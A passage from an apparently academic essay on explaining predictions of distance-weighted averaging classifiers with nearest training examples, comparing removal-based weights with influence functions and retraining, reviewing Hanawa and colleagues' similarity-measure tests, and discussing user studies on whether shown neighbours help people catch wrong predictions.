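The support influence of Wang and Sabuncu measures removal from the average. The influence functions of Koh and Liang aim at retraining. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, give the definition: train once with instance i and once without it, and take the increase in the loss on the test input. Since this would require a new training run for every instance, influence functions use the approximation

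change in test loss ≈ (1/n) gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

where g is the gradient of the loss on the test input, gᵢ the gradient of the loss on training instance i, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.

A small example shows how much removal and retraining can differ. The training set has three boots photographed with a grey border, three bags with a white border, and one boot with a white border. The network learns whichever of two embeddings has the lower DWAC loss, summed over the training pictures. The first embedding depends only on shape, and puts all boots at one point and all bags at another, a squared distance of 4 apart. The second depends only on the border, and puts all grey-bordered pictures at one point and all white-bordered pictures at another, a squared distance of 9 apart. The new picture is a bag with a grey border.

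| Embedding | Loss with all seven pictures | Loss without the white-bordered boot | Probability of "bag" for the new picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Border | 10.2 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Trained on all seven pictures, the network learns to use shape and correctly classifies the new picture as a bag. The white-bordered boot ranks last, with a normalised weight of only 0.6%, and removing it from the average raises the probability of "bag" from 0.976 to 0.982. By this measure, the boot hardly matters and even counts slightly against the prediction. But if the boot had been left out of training, the network would have learned to use the border instead and classified the new picture as a boot with near certainty.

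In a training set of 50,000 pictures, a single picture will rarely matter this much, but a few hundred white-bordered pictures of boots could easily have the same effect together, and none of them would stand out in the explanation.

Influence functions could in principle detect such an effect, but their formula describes small changes around a fixed solution, and in the example the network jumps from one solution to another. The approximation also assumes a strictly convex loss, which deep networks don't have. The matrix H has one row and one column for each network parameter, so for MobileNetV2, a compact image network with 2.2 million parameters, it has about 5 × 10¹² entries. Hanawa and colleagues left influence functions out of their tests on this network because the calculation took too long, even with a method that avoids inverting the matrix directly.

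Averaging also complicates the use of influence functions. Deleting instance i in ordinary training removes one term from the total loss, but in DWAC it also changes the losses on other instances, because i serves as their neighbour. The new total is the old one, minus the loss on i, plus the sum of i's support influences on all the other instances. An influence function for DWAC would need the gradient of this whole change, so applying the standard formula to the loss on i alone would miss part of the effect.

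Retraining is also a noisy way to measure an instance's effect. DWAC's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST had a standard deviation of 0.002, or about 20 of the 10,000 test images, over five trials with different splits of the training data. If random variation between runs changes even a fraction of that many predictions, detecting the effect of one instance would take many runs with and without it.

Influence functions also tend to select the same few training instances for different predictions. When Hanawa and colleagues applied them to CIFAR-10, a few training images with very large gradients repeatedly ranked highest for test images of many classes.

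A good reply to this objection is that removing instances tests something different from retraining the network. The weights show how a trained network reached a prediction, which is enough to check the decision or correct a label in the support set. Explaining why the network came to compare pictures by shape requires evidence about training.

Training the network on one part of the data and averaging over another would also make the two answers agree. The instances in the support set would then have no effect on the embedding, so removing one from the average would remove its entire effect on the prediction. However, the network would have less data to learn from. A frozen network pretrained on other data avoids this problem, and the results of Jia and colleagues suggest that for some networks averaging then works about as well as a linear classifier. The explanation would still omit the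 instances that shaped the embedding, but readers would not mistake the listed instances for them.

### Similar, or merely in the same class

Two inputs may be close only because the network has given them the same label. If training clusters each class tightly enough, the nearest instances are an arbitrary sample of the predicted class and add little information beyond the prediction. This may have been true of the transport worker's five neighbours, which had weights of 0.999.

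Hanawa and colleagues devised a way to test for this. They compared 14 measures of how relevant a training instance is to a test input, including Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer, which is close to what DWAC uses. The data were two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables. They trained each network on a sample of the data, drew 500 test inputs, and repeated the procedure ten times. Each measure then faced three tests:

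- **Randomisation.** Rank the training instances by relevance, once with the trained network and once with a network whose parameters are random. The two rankings should have a correlation near zero, or the explanation hardly depends on what the network has learned.
- **Same class.** The most relevant training instance should have the label that the network predicts.
- **Same subclass.** Assign the original classes at random to two new ones, so that one class might contain cats, lorries and frogs, and train a network to tell the two apart. For a correctly classified cat, the most relevant training instance should be another cat.

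The table gives the results for distance in the last hidden layer. Its final column is the expected success rate from picking a random instance of the right new class. This rate is 2/c when the c original classes are equally common, however they are divided among the new classes.

| Dataset and network | Correlation with random network | Same class | Same subclass | Same subclass by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
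| MNIST digits, small convolutional network | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, MobileNetV2 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small convolutional network | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| TREC questions, recurrent network | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| AG News articles, recurrent network | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Vehicle (table), perceptron | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
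| Segment (table), perceptron | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

Distance in the last layer did well on the same-class test, averaging 0.88. Hanawa and colleagues also count it as passing the randomisation test. That verdict is lenient for Segment, where a correlation of 0.62 means a network with random parameters would rank the training instances in much the same order.

The subclass results are the most important here, and they also vary the most. On digits and Segment, the nearest training instance nearly always belonged to the same subclass as the test instance. On CIFAR-10 and AG News, it shared the subclass only slightly more often than a random member of the class did. With MobileNetV2, the nearest training photograph always had the predicted label but usually showed a different kind of object.

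When Hanawa and colleagues measured the cosine between the activities of all the hidden layers together, the success rate for MobileNetV2 was 0.71, compared with 0.32 for the last layer alone. The earlier layers evidently still held the finer information that separated cats from frogs. However, using all the layers failed the randomisation test on other datasets, with correlations as high as 0.78.

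The best measure overall was the cosine between two gradients of the loss, which averaged 0.996 on the same-class test and 0.75 on the same-subclass test. Hanawa and colleagues show that, for a linear softmax classifier, it equals the cosine between the two inputs times the cosine between their errors, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct labels. The second factor can be negative only when the labels differ, so the measure favours instances with the predicted label whether or not the inputs look alike. This bias accounts for part of the measure's advantage and makes its same-class score weak evidence that it explains anything. The bias can't account for the good subclass results, because the cosine between the errors alone scored at chance level on that test.

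Influence functions scored only 0.37 on the same-class test, which shows that they are unsuitable for finding similar examples. It does not show that they poorly estimate the effect of retraining, because an instance of another class can have a large effect, as the white-bordered boot did.

All of these networks had softmax heads, so the results apply only partly to networks trained by averaging. For DWAC, the same-class test is identical to top-k agreement with k = 1, which Card and colleagues measured. The average over their nine datasets is 0.89, almost the same as Hanawa and colleagues' 0.88, although the datasets are mostly different.

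A failure also means something different in an averaging classifier, where a nearest instance with another label counts against the prediction, as in the example with six training instances. Hanawa and colleagues argue that an explanation like "this is a cat because a similar picture was a dog" looks broken, and that people may stop using a model that seems to make such mistakes. In an averaging classifier, though, leaving out the instance with the other label would make the explanation more convincing but less accurate.

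The subclass test is the one most worth repeating, and DWAC could pass or fail it. The closest evidence is favourable, as the NCA network that Wu and colleagues trained on coarse labels was clearly better than a softmax network at predicting fine classes from neighbours. But that network compared each photograph with the whole training set and had 128 coordinates. A DWAC for two classes normally has two coordinates and learns from small batches, which leaves much less room for finer distinctions. For a weighted average, measuring the share of the total weight that falls on the right subclass would be better than looking only at the nearest instance.

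### What people do with nearest examples

None of these tests involves people. Card and colleagues write that judging an explanation requires careful user studies, which they leave to future work. Other researchers have shown nearest training examples to people, with mixed results.

Nguyen and colleagues ran one of the larger studies. After removing the least accurate participants, they had 354 people on ImageNet and 355 on bird species. Each person saw a picture, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group used a softmax network without an explanation. Another used a nearest-neighbour classifier and saw up to five of the neighbours behind its prediction. Two more groups, one using EMD-Corr and the other CHM-Corr, saw neighbours with marked patches. About 60 people used each classifier on each dataset.

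The participants were not experts, but they had to judge a few practice pictures without a mistake before the main test of 30 pictures. Before each decision they also saw a few typical images of the predicted class (six for birds). The group without an explanation therefore saw training images too, though these were not chosen for their similarity to the picture being judged.

Half of the predictions were wrong by design, so one can work out two figures for the birds from the overall accuracy, the 96.3% and the 50.3% in the table.

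| Shown with the prediction | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9 | 41.2 | 65.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3 | 33.2 | 64.8 |
| Neighbours with patches, EMD-Corr | 84.9 | 50.3 | 67.6 |
| Neighbours with patches, CHM-Corr | 86.0 | 53.5 | 69.7 |

People who saw plain neighbours accepted about 6 percentage points more of the correct predictions than people who saw no explanation, and 8 points more of the wrong ones. Marked patches made people more sceptical of both correct and wrong predictions.

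Which is better depends on how often the classifier is wrong. On the whole bird test set, the nearest-neighbour classifier is right for 85.5% of pictures. If people accepted and rejected its predictions at the same rates as in the study, they would judge 87.1% of them correctly, compared with 83.0% for the group without an explanation and 80.5% for the CHM-Corr group. Each figure uses the accuracy of that group's own classifier. People using the nearest-neighbour classifier would also accept more mistakes, about 9.7 per hundred pictures against 8.3 and 7.8. In medicine, the harm from these extra mistakes could easily outweigh the gain in correct judgements.

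This estimate rests on a strong assumption, because people may behave differently when errors are rare. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy would be if the classifier decided the cases in which it was most confident and people decided the rest. On birds, accuracy would fall from 87.4% for the classifier alone to 86.7% with plain neighbours, but would rise from 85.5% to 86.3% with CHM-Corr.

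On ImageNet, where most people know the classes, the group without an explanation did best, with 81.6% overall accuracy against 75.8% for the group shown plain neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues point out that each group saw a different classifier's pictures and decisions, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference. An earlier study by some of the same researchers used a single classifier and found nearest neighbours helpful.

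The cleanest comparison in the 2022 study is between people who saw the CHM-Corr neighbours with the patches marked and people who saw them unmarked. Marking the patches raised accuracy on birds from 65.7% to 69.7%, a statistically significant increase, but made no clear difference on ImageNet.

Neighbours can make a wrong prediction more convincing even when they are a perfectly faithful explanation of it. A nearest-neighbour classifier makes a mistake when training images of the wrong class lie close to the picture, and the user then sees those same images. In one case, both the plain classifier and CHM-Corr gave a bird the wrong species. All four people who saw the plain neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw the CHM-Corr neighbours rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that plain neighbours are too much alike and that a more varied set gives people more reason to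 doubt the label.

The choice of neighbours made this worse. Nguyen and colleagues showed only neighbours from the predicted class, even if some of the 20 that voted belonged to other classes. The only sign of disagreement was the confidence, the percentage of the 20 with the predicted label. A DWAC explanation that listed the nearest instances regardless of label would sometimes include one with a different label from the prediction, which might help people notice mistakes.

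In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) randomly assigned 274 participants to see an AI's advice alone, with the important features, with examples, or with both. Participants made one decision before seeing the advice and a final one afterwards, which let the researchers distinguish people who gave up a correct answer because of bad advice from those who would have been wrong anyway. None of the explanations improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret.

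Casolin and colleagues also review earlier studies with conflicting results. Humer and colleagues found that examples helped people identify wrong advice in an image task. Du and colleagues found no significant difference between examples and feature contributions in a clinical task. In a study by Chen and colleagues, people were more accurate with examples, though they often said feature-based explanations were easier to use. Morrison and colleagues found that examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were especially deceptive, so adding contradictory neighbours to a DWAC explanation is far from certain to help.

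Some researchers now use language models in place of participants, although the models' answers are not evidence of how people would react. *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, a 2026 study of this kind, includes a prompt for a model to act as a participant who judges income predictions from census data, the same task as in the example of the transport worker and the cleaner. The prompt gives the two nearest training neighbours, their labels, and the AI's prediction for each. Those predictions would be a useful addition to a DWAC explanation, because a neighbour that the classifier gets wrong deserves less trust.

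None of these studies showed participants the weight of each example. The closest measure was the confidence that Nguyen and colleagues displayed, which equals the total normalised weight of the predicted class when 20 neighbours count equally. However, it does not show how close those neighbours are. The four boots with kernel weights around 0.97 and the four pairs of trousers with weights between 0.15 and 0.27 would have looked equally good to participants, because each row shows four similar pictures with the right label.

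Low kernel weights might have warned people about some of the wrong predictions they accepted, but might also have led them to reject correct predictions, such as the one for the trousers. An experiment could test this by showing two groups the same DWAC predictions and neighbours, and showing the kernel weights to only one group. The share of wrong predictions should be close to the classifier's real error rate. Participants should make a first decision before they see the classifier's advice, and the analysis should count the wrong predictions they accept separately from the correct ones they reject.
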